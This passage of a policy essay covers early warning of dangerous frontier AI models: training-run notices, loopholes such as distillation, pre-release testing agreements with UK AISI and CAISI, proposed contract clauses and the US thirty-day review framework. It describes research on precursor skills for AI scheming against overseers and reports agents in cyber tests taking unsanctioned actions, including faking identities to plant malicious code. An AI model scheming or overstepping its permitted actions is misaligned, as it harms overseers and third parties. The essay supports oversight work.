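| Dates of major checkpoints | Arranging tests before training ends |
| Planned release date, and whether the weights will be public | Setting the release clock and the open-weight clock |
| Protection of the weights | Judging the risk of theft before release |
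| Contact person, and a promise to report changes | Keeping all the other entries up to date |

Most of this information already exists. The Commission advises developers who contest a classification to submit forecast or actual test scores, the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, and the tools they expect it to use. The Commerce Department's questions would have covered security and test results. Neither government included the release date, and without it nobody can calculate how much warning the notice gives.

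Updates to the notice matter because training plans change. A developer may add chips halfway through and finish early, or extend a run that is going well. Officials relying on a January notice that hasn't been updated by June can misjudge how much time they have left.

### What the size of a run leaves out

Two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different abilities, depending on the data and methods used. The European Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for capability and gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A general-purpose model trained with more computation is likely to be better overall, but governments cannot tell from the total whether it will be better at writing poetry or at breaking into networks.

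Training after the main run can also bring surprises. The Commission counts it towards the total, along with the computation used to generate private synthetic training data. If a developer generates a hundred samples and keeps ten, all hundred count. But a developer that files its notice before the run can only guess at this later work. The Commission also treats everything the same developer later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The developer would therefore apparently not need to file a second notice for a major upgrade, even if it added a dangerous ability.

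The size of a training run does not include the computation used when the finished model runs. A developer or customer can let the model reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem, or run it inside software that gives it tools and breaks a task into steps. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2024 that these methods may bring out abilities in less advanced models that only the most advanced models otherwise have. A government that rated a model "moderate" based on its training run may have to reassess it a year later.

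The largest gap is probably distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. The Commission's method counts the computation used to train the smaller model, including generating any private training data, but not the computation that went into the stronger model. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the original and 5 × 10²⁴ on the copy. The copy would be at half the European threshold, so the developer would not have to give notice of it, although it may have inherited much of what made the original dangerous.

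There is a similar gap when one company adapts another's model. Under the Commission's FAQ, the second company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training did. Anyone using less than that can adapt an open-weight model without telling the Commission. These gaps matter most for estimating when open-weight models will gain an ability, because copying and adapting are among the cheapest ways to give them one.

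The American duty would also have missed both methods. The Commerce proposal covered only people and companies in the United States, including the foreign branches of American companies, so it would not have applied to a Chinese company training at home. Order 14110 partly addressed this gap by telling Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. Those rules would still not have covered a foreign developer using its own chips.

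### Reporting dangerous abilities as they appear

A government that knows a run is under way can also ask the developer what its tests have found so far. Developers test their models during training, and an early result may show a danger well before release. On the 145-day run, checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through would fall on about days 36, 72 and 109.

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, want developers to report such results as soon as they have them. They complain that governments usually learn about a model's abilities at launch or later. By their account, OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, on 8 August, 86 days later.

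They propose breaking each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that the dangerous one requires. Developers and government institutes would agree on these in advance and arrange them in zones, from harmless to unacceptable. Their main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers do not share. A model cannot plan to undermine its overseers unless it can reason about others having power over it. It also has to be able to pursue a goal covertly before it can do so under close supervision. Each time a model acquired one of these skills, the developer would tell a government institute, which would alert its counterparts abroad.

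Unlike a training-run notice, this would give a government a reason to worry about one danger and not another. It is weakest at the two ends of the scale. The early skills are so general that nearly every new model will have them, and an institute that received an alert for each model would soon stop reading the alerts. The late skills are specific enough to act on but may appear only shortly before the dangerous ability itself. The middle of the scale could provide weeks or months of warning, depending on how quickly models move through it. Pistillo and Stix offer the scheming example only as an illustration, and it includes no timings. An institute could begin to collect them by testing successive checkpoints of the same model.

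Pistillo and Stix also criticise the EU's two-week deadline for notice as too slow. Seven months later, the Commission's guidelines moved the duty to notify to the planning stage for models that will cross the computation threshold. The criticism still holds for a model's abilities, because once a developer has filed its notice, Article 52 does not require it to notify the Commission again when a test during training shows something alarming.

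O'Brien and colleagues propose a process for handling reports of dangerous abilities. They borrow from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. A company, government tester or independent researcher who finds a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. Each type of danger would have a lead agency, so responsibility would be clear when a report arrives.

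In one imagined case, a developer finds before release that its model is very good at cyber-attacks and reports this to the government. Officials escalate the report to the National Security Council, and the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch weaknesses in essential services. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

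The story depends on the agencies having that year. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks in four to seven months, which would give the agencies about half as long. The case still shows why the coordinator should know the defenders in advance, because a government with four months can't take a month to decide whom to call.

Both proposals need a clearer definition of a dangerous ability than anyone had in 2024. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed raised this point independently. If the definition is vague, cautious companies will report everything to avoid liability and others will report nothing.

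### Objections and replies

Reporting would place little burden on companies. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies would be over the thresholds, and that its quarterly system would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, a trivial expense for a company that can afford 100,000 advanced chips. The total would rise if more companies crossed the thresholds, but the order allowed the department to change them.

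Keeping the information secret is a more serious problem. A notice reveals how large a company's next model will be and perhaps when it will arrive, and the Commerce Department called this information "extremely sensitive". O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared sharing test results with governments could leak trade secrets and damage their reputations. A thief who stole a report of dangerous abilities could also learn what is possible and where to look for it. Pistillo and Stix also discuss the worry that news of one company's progress will make its rivals rush and cut corners on safety.

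Governments have partial answers to this. The American proposal treated all submissions as confidential under the Defense Production Act, and developers send their European notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Pistillo and Stix would increase protection as an ability comes closer to the unacceptable zone, up to formal classification and security clearances for selected company staff. They suggest that institutes could send each other a short version that contains the warning but not the technical details. This secrecy slows warnings, though. A hospital's head of security probably has no clearance, so an institute should prepare a version it can share at the same time as the secret one.

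Companies may also hesitate to report a problem to an authority that can fine them. Pistillo and Stix therefore prefer reporting to institutes that are not regulators, a description that fits UK AISI and CAISI better than the EU's AI Office. For the AI Office, they propose either an internal barrier between the staff who receive reports and the staff who enforce the law, or protection from penalties for companies that report in good faith. EU competition law already offers similar protection by giving complete immunity from fines to the first cartel member that provides enough evidence for an investigation. However, if the body receiving reports has no legal powers, a company can decline to report at all.

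Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation to the American proposal's use of computing thresholds. Any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross it, and officials have to read notices about models that raise no concern. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given ability with less computation, so dangerous models fall below the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department believed that 10²⁶ FLOP exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A run of that size takes six days on the 500,000 chips in the table above.

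The usual reply is to update the threshold. The Commission can change the European threshold and add other tests of capability. It can also classify a model that falls below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but this does not help with early notice because the Commission has to know about the model first. Computation remains the usual trigger because it is the only relevant quantity that a developer can estimate before the model exists. A government can accept the threshold's faults if it uses the threshold only to decide who has to send a notice, and relies on forecasts, checkpoint tests and later reports to decide how worried to be.

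## Secure access before release, by agreement or by law

A government learns from a training-run notice that a model is coming, but an institute has to run the model to find out what it can do. That requires either the developer's consent or a legal power. UK AISI and CAISI have always worked by consent, so the warning they get depends on what developers have agreed to give them.

### The agreements so far

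The earliest understanding dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Press reports the following spring suggested that companies were slow to honour this understanding. In May 2024 the institute wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies", but it mentioned only one pre-release test, of an unnamed model. A promise to collaborate sets no date for handing over a model, so it was hard to show that any company had broken it.

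Britain's access has grown since then. By October 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the institute had early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had evaluated all of their recent core frontier models (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said the institute got its first look "well before deployment", but did not give a number of days.

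Ministers have disclosed less about other companies. Narayan answered a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. He said that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

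The United States announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Under these memoranda of understanding, the US institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also study ways to reduce the risks and suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding.

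On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST said the agreements cover testing before and after release, support work in classified settings and have the "flexibility" to keep up with advances in AI. That flexibility helps an institute add a new test, but it may equally help a developer launch early. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing of its own when it signed them, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

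| Developer | Early access for UK AISI, as publicly known | Agreement with CAISI, as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Recent core models, including Gemini 3 | Signed in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024; recent core models | Signed in August 2024, since renegotiated |
| OpenAI | Recent core models | Signed in August 2024, since renegotiated |
| xAI | Government declined to comment | Signed in May 2026 |
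| Microsoft | Not among the companies Narayan named | Signed in May 2026 |
| Meta | Joined the Bletchley understanding; government declined to comment | None announced |

None of these public accounts gives a minimum number of days. The American announcements describe the agreements without reproducing them, so the full texts may contain an unpublished minimum. The thirty-day period in the US framework comes from a separate instrument, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

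### Clauses a government should want

An access agreement has to name the event that starts access, and "prior to public release" is a poor choice because a developer could comply by handing over a model three hours before launch. The word "public" adds another problem. A developer could supply a model to selected companies for two months, give the institute access the day before general release, and still comply, even though the window for testing before deployment closed when those companies received the model.

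A better trigger is an event inside the company, such as the end of the main training run or the model's first use by staff outside the team that built it. The second would also give the institute some view of internal use. Developers can fairly object that many internal models never reach a customer and that testing them all would waste time. The clause could therefore cover only models the developer expects to release, or that beat its best released model on agreed benchmarks.

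The minimum number of days should follow from what the government wants to do before launch:

minimum days = testing days + reporting days + response time

With 14 days of testing and four of reporting, a government that wants time for a ministers' letter, which takes eight days, needs 26 days. One that wants time for the median organisation to patch its systems, which takes 43 days, needs 61 days.

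The agreed access period should start when the testers can run the model. Suppose an agreement promises 30 days from "delivery", and the institute spends the first five setting up accounts and compute quotas. Testing and reporting take 18 of the remaining 25 days, which leaves only seven, so the ministers' letter is a day late.

A fixed minimum period costs a developer sales if a rival launches first, and an agreement with one company cannot remove that cost. The institute could reduce it by agreeing in writing to a shorter period for a model that differs little from its predecessor. The written agreement would name the government official who approved the exception.

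The agreement also has to specify which version of the model the institute gets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that testing before release typically uses development checkpoints rather than the finished product. In the July hearing, Charlie Maynard MP said that UK AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim and came from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. A clause guaranteeing the institute access to the release candidate, the version the developer intends to ship, would have left less room for this dispute.

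"The model" can mean the base model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and network access, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raised the question of which one a British testing duty would cover. Customers increasingly use the agent, so an institute that receives only the base model may have to build its own tools for it, which takes up testing time and may produce an agent weaker than the one being sold.

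The institute needs a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and it also needs the commercial version so that it can measure how well the safeguards work. CAISI often receives the reduced-safeguard version by custom, and a clause would entitle it to that version.

Developers have good reason to attach conditions to access. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. eWeek reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those tests, 17 by agents using Mythos 5 and two by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but a developer that knows about these tests will ask how the institute plans to contain the next model. The two sides should agree on this before testing starts, because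 otherwise the negotiation will use up testing time.

Changes to the model can also reduce the time left for testing. If a developer retrains a model on day 25 of a 30-day window, five days remain, but even a light round of automated tests takes 7 to 14 days, including checks and reporting. The agreement should require notice of any significant change and restore enough days to repeat the affected tests. The same duty should continue after launch.

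Confidentiality terms determine who besides the developer can learn the results. Narayan said UK AISI already shares what it learns with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, and CAISI brings in experts from other US agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. A written right to share results would protect this practice if a company objected to a particular result.

Access for allied governments is less settled. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unknown whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had already said in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models. An agreement between UK AISI and a developer cannot override American restrictions, but it can require the developer to tell the institute immediately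 when one applies.

Control over publication matters less for early warning, because officials can act on a private report, but it does matter for judging whether the arrangement works. When Maynard questioned the institute's tests, Narayan pointed him to the developers' own system cards. Developers write those cards and decide how much of the institute's work to include. A fairer clause would let the institute publish its own summary at launch. The company would have a few days beforehand to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but no veto over the conclusions.

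In return, the institute has to protect what it receives. Hurel and colleagues, whose study drew on 39 experts and had Google's support, list seven security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen login details. The risks generally grow with the depth of access, from "black-box" testers, who only send the model questions and read its answers, to "white-box" testers, who can also inspect its weights and training data. The study concerns private evaluators, but government testers handle the same secrets. One of its principles is that access should be limited in time. An institute can accept this if the access is renewable, since a blanket expiry at launch would end its testing just as updates to the model begin.

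The following wording is a starting point for negotiators:

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Access starts when the company's staff outside the development team first use the model, or when main training ends, whichever comes first. |
| Minimum days | The company will not release the model to anyone outside the company until the institute has had [number] full days of working access. |
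| Version | The company will supply the release candidate, with the tools it plans to ship, for at least the last [number] of those days. |
| Safeguards | The company will also supply a version without refusals or filters, under the containment rules in the annex. |
| Changes | The company will report significant changes within one day and allow time to repeat the affected tests, before and after release. |
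| Ministers and allies | The institute may share any finding with ministers, security agencies and the allied governments named in the annex. |
| Publication | The institute may publish a summary from the day of release. The company has five days to ask for the removal of secrets. |
| Security | The institute will limit access to named staff, keep a log of their use and report any breach within one day. |

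### The case for voluntary access

Narayan defends the voluntary system by pointing to its results. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had early access to models because a law required it. Britain was also the only country outside the United States with early access to closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies are not incorporated in Britain and do not train their models there, so Parliament has limited power over them. In his view, they cooperate because the institute is good at testing. He asked why a mechanism that works should be replaced, though he did not rule out giving it a basis in law.

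Britain might lose some cooperation by switching from voluntary access to a legal duty. A company that cooperates willingly may lend engineers, explain odd results and offer a version of its model without safeguards. If the law compels it to give access, it may do only what is required, wait until the deadline and communicate through its lawyers.

The comparison with other countries is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any had tried requiring access by law. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 25 days after Narayan spoke. Voluntary access can also end. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) describes a briefing that same week, at which researchers told MPs that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced systems. A day later, the Commons science committee warned that Britain might not be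 able to rely even on its allies.

Maynard pressed the minister, Narayan, on what access achieves when Britain cannot stop a launch. Narayan conceded that Britain cannot stop American models and added that it cannot stop capable Chinese models either, many of which have public weights. He concluded that the country has to prepare for these risks because it cannot contain them. This is a good argument against relying on a power to block releases. But preparation takes time, so a government that depends on it has even more reason to want a guaranteed number of days of access before release.

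Labour MP Anneliese Dodds made a different criticism in May. She said the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). The government would not say whether the institute had early access to xAI's models, so the case is hard to use for or against her view. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute never saw the relevant version, missed the problem, or found it and could not make xAI act. A legal right of access would help only if the institute never saw that version.

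Parliament has had trouble getting answers too. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to UK AISI's director that the institute had left its July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date during the recess. Companies may speak more freely to an institute that keeps their secrets, but without published terms the public has to trust both parties. MPs are the obvious people to check the arrangement on the public's behalf.

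The American agreements show another weakness. CAISI renegotiated the 2024 memoranda after a change of administration, and the public cannot see what it gained or gave up. According to Tom's Hardware, the announcement of the new agreements came one day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, so the reports cannot explain the agreements. Still, developers that expect a law have a reason to show that voluntary access is enough, and such access may work best while a law remains possible. The inspection clause that the British government tabled in October keeps that possibility open.

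### The Paris Call

The newest international promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is also voluntary. Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the same day. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

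Developers that signed the declaration agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration names no one but the developer to judge what is appropriate, and a company that already gives evaluators two days can continue to do so. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported.

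Defenders of the Paris Call can reply that nine governments and nine companies could hardly have agreed on more in one meeting, and that evaluators need different access to different models. The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, share timely information on serious incidents and work on early warning systems. An institute could cite those promises when it negotiates the clauses on publication and allies, but not when it negotiates the number of days, which the Paris Call does not specify.

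### Access by law in Europe and China

The European Union has gone furthest among democracies. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission sets the deadline, and a company that refuses risks a fine.

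This gives the Commission much more power over a reluctant developer than UK AISI or CAISI has. But the Act lets a developer that has met its other duties release a model before the Commission has tested it. To get access, the Commission must first decide to investigate, give its reasons and make a request. The power is better suited to investigating a model that already worries officials than to warning them about a new one.

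China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before launching a public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. This shows that a large AI industry can operate under a compulsory check. The check has two weaknesses as a model for early warning. The assessment focuses much more on what a service tells its users, including politically forbidden content, than on whether a model can break into networks. The measures also exempt research and internal use not offered to the public, so they don't cover the stage that Western governments find hardest to see.

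### Amodei's proposals and the American bills

Some of the most detailed proposals for compulsory testing come from a developer, Anthropic. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that President Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory for four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his complaint that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly.

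Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, by companies that earn over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Quartz (2026) reported that the government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months. According to The Decoder, Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators to keep developers from choosing a lenient one. The financial thresholds would exempt small companies, including any that published the weights of a dangerous model.

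On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, access like that of employees. A speed limit would stop AI systems from taking over their own development, and the government would help set the pace of frontier development. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

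Embedded evaluators would bring the largest change for early warning, because they would see a model during training and internal use without waiting for the company to offer it. They could warn the government only if they were free to report what they saw. The waiting period could also help, although it restricts the developer's internal use of the model and not its release. If the developer also held back release for that time, 18 days of testing and reporting would leave 42 to 72 days before release, while the median organisation needs 43 days to patch a flaw.

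Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). One reason for suspicion is that he runs a leading competitor. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

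Anthropic's self-interest is a reason to check the details of its proposals. Amodei opposes letting the new rules shield companies from lawsuits and wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Neither position obviously favours Anthropic. The company's draft bill is more open to criticism. It would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*). A high threshold makes sense for a power to block a product, but if it also governed access, officials would need to know that a model was dangerous before they could test it.

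A US House bill introduced in July would require outside audits and let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The value of an emergency order for early warning depends on the testing done before it, because an official who first sees a model on launch day will not have the evidence to suspend it.

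The most practical objection to compulsory testing is that nobody is ready to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a regime proposed by OpenAI and found that the proposal described the override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. Most of what would make the regime work "has yet to be built". A legal duty to test every model within a fixed period could create a backlog, or lead assessors to approve models they have barely examined.

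That argument is strong against requiring a government licence for each release, but much weaker against a legal right of access. UK AISI and CAISI already test models, and a law could specify what triggers their access and guarantee them a minimum number of days with the right version, without making them certify anything. The developer could launch even if they had not finished in time. Such a law would also remove the main commercial objection to waiting, because rivals would have to wait too. Details such as containment rules and the format of reports can stay in agreements that developers and testers revise as models change.

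The United States is in the best position to pass such a law, since most of the leading developers are American. Britain has less leverage. It could fine a company that launches there without giving the institute the required days of access, but a developer could respond by staying out of the British market, and attackers abroad could still use its model against British hospitals. Britain would then depend on the developer's goodwill or on test results from the US government, so it has as much reason to negotiate over how allies share findings as over the number of days.

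## Set the length of the testing period: the US thirty-day framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order directs agencies to strengthen the country's cyber defences (Section 2) and to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models before release (Section 3).

### From a classified benchmark to release

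The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process in five steps. Two of them mention the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Agencies build a classified test of advanced cyber capability and choose a threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and NIST |
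| Designation | An official decides what counts as a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA, consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA |
| Government access | The developer lets the government use the model for up to 30 days | The developer; the order names no agency to do the testing |
| Trusted partners | Selected organisations get the model early | The developer and the government together; the order names no agency |
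| Release | The developer supplies the partners first and other customers later | The developer |

The framework does not name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role on the benchmark. Yet CAISI has tested more new models than any other part of the government is known to have tested.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't check whether its model is over the threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies whose models have significant cyber capabilities to expect to ask the government whether they are. A developer can ask while the model is still under development, which would give officials some notice before the thirty days begin. The order sets no deadline for the answer, so if a developer asks late and waits for a decision before granting full access, part of the testing period may be gone by the time the NSA director decides.

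The order also provides that nothing in Section 3 shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and still an adviser, pushed for this language with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Lawfare described the clause as an answer to people who feared that licensing would be introduced indirectly. Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, so the clause may have been a very small concession.

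The clause limits only Section 3, and agencies keep their other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". This fairly describes the pressure on companies, but the pressure doesn't make the warning more predictable, because a developer that cooperates out of fear of export controls still has no fixed number of days of access to provide.

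### Where the thirty days begin and end

The order provides for access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often changed both the length of access and the release it precedes. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that the government would get models 30 days before their public release. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* and Fortune (2026) also counted from public release, though Fortune kept the "up to". The Congressional Research Service counts from release to the partners, as the order does.

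The release of GPT-5.6 shows how much the end date matters. OpenAI gave the model to its first partners on 26 June 2026, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The framework did not exist then, so the table only applies the two ways of counting to those dates, treating 8 July as the day of public release.

| | Counted back from release to partners | Counted back from public release |
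|---|---|---|
| Earliest start of government access | 27 May | 8 June |
| Days before partners receive the model | 30 | 18 |
| Days before the public receives it | 42 | 30 |

The two start dates are 12 days apart. If testing took 14 days and reporting took four, officials who started on 27 May would have had 12 days left before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model. Officials who started on 8 June would have finished on the day the partners received it. A ministry that plans from the press version could therefore lose all of its usable warning time without noticing.

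The order's end date is the right one for early warning because it matches the end of the testing window. However, the order provides no way to count the period if a developer has no partners and releases a model to everyone at once. It also counts from the *planned* date, so a developer that brings its launch forward by a week shortens the period by a week, and the order does not require it to wait.

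The words "up to" are a bigger weakness because they make thirty days a maximum, so a developer that grants access for only three days still complies. A fourteen-day minimum would guarantee a government more access than a ninety-day maximum does. Anyone copying the American model should keep its end date but replace "up to" with "at least". The order does not stop a developer from giving CAISI longer access under their separate agreement.

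### How ninety days became thirty

The length of the testing period changed several times in two weeks. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft under which developers would share models at least 90 days before public release. The text that leaked after Trump declined to sign it was weaker. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed that text, which provided for access "up to 90 days" before release to trusted partners. Either the draft had changed or Axios' sources had described it imprecisely.

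Gold and Holmes reported for CNN, in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, that some of the companies in the talks wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump was due to sign the 90-day version on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He had spoken in the previous day or so with Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

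WIRED reported that senior aides then persuaded the President that he could not put off a framework indefinitely. He approved a thirty-day version on the evening of 1 June, and aides finished the wording the next morning. Axios credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The period was cut from 90 days to 30, and NIST would now be consulted through the Commerce Secretary. BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought Sacks had lost the larger fight, because practically the same document was signed.

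Thirty days looks like a compromise between two negotiating positions. The accounts of the talks describe who wanted which number, but none mentions an estimate of how long the tests would take or how long agencies would need to act on the results.

### Arguments over the length

The main argument for a short period was competition with China. Gizmodo reported that Sacks told Trump federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge. Trump raised the same concern in public, saying of the order, "I really thought that could've been a blocker," after remarking that the United States was leading China and everybody else.

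The argument has some force against a ninety-day testing period. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and the best of those models are Chinese. If an American company held back a finished model for ninety days, customers could lose up to three months of a lead that may last only four. With a thirty-day period, they would lose one month.

But these figures assume that the company would otherwise have launched on the day the review began. Developers need time after training to add safeguards and prepare the launch, and government tests can run alongside that work. The review delays the launch only by the number of days that testing continues after the company is ready. That delay could be close to zero for a fourteen-day review and is probably substantial for a ninety-day one. The company can also train its next model during the review.

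Sacks also argued that companies were already cooperating. The main developers did have agreements with CAISI, but those agreements have no public minimum period. His third worry was that a voluntary review would one day become compulsory. That is an argument against any framework, and shortening the period does little to answer it. Cooksey noted that this fear remained after the signing.

In May, Axios reported a more practical objection from a tech industry source, who asked whether sharing a model with Washington for up to 90 days would prevent the company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. If so, a longer American testing period could leave UK AISI less time to test. A government can avoid this by stating in the framework that allied institutes may test at the same time, which would not lengthen the testing period.

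On the other side, more than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon, wrote to the President before the planned signing, urging him to sign and calling for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. The main argument for a longer period is that patching has to follow the tests. The median time to patch is 43 days, so thirty days would be too short even if testing took no time.

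Two minimum testing periods may also work better than one. A framework could set a short minimum for every covered model and a longer one for any model that scored much higher than its predecessors on the benchmark. Companies would then know in advance what would cause a delay, and most launches would go ahead quickly.

### The framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the framework, and the final seven-page document is dated 31 July. On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies present agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

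The public knows the framework's contents only through people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials from different parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. During the thirty days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

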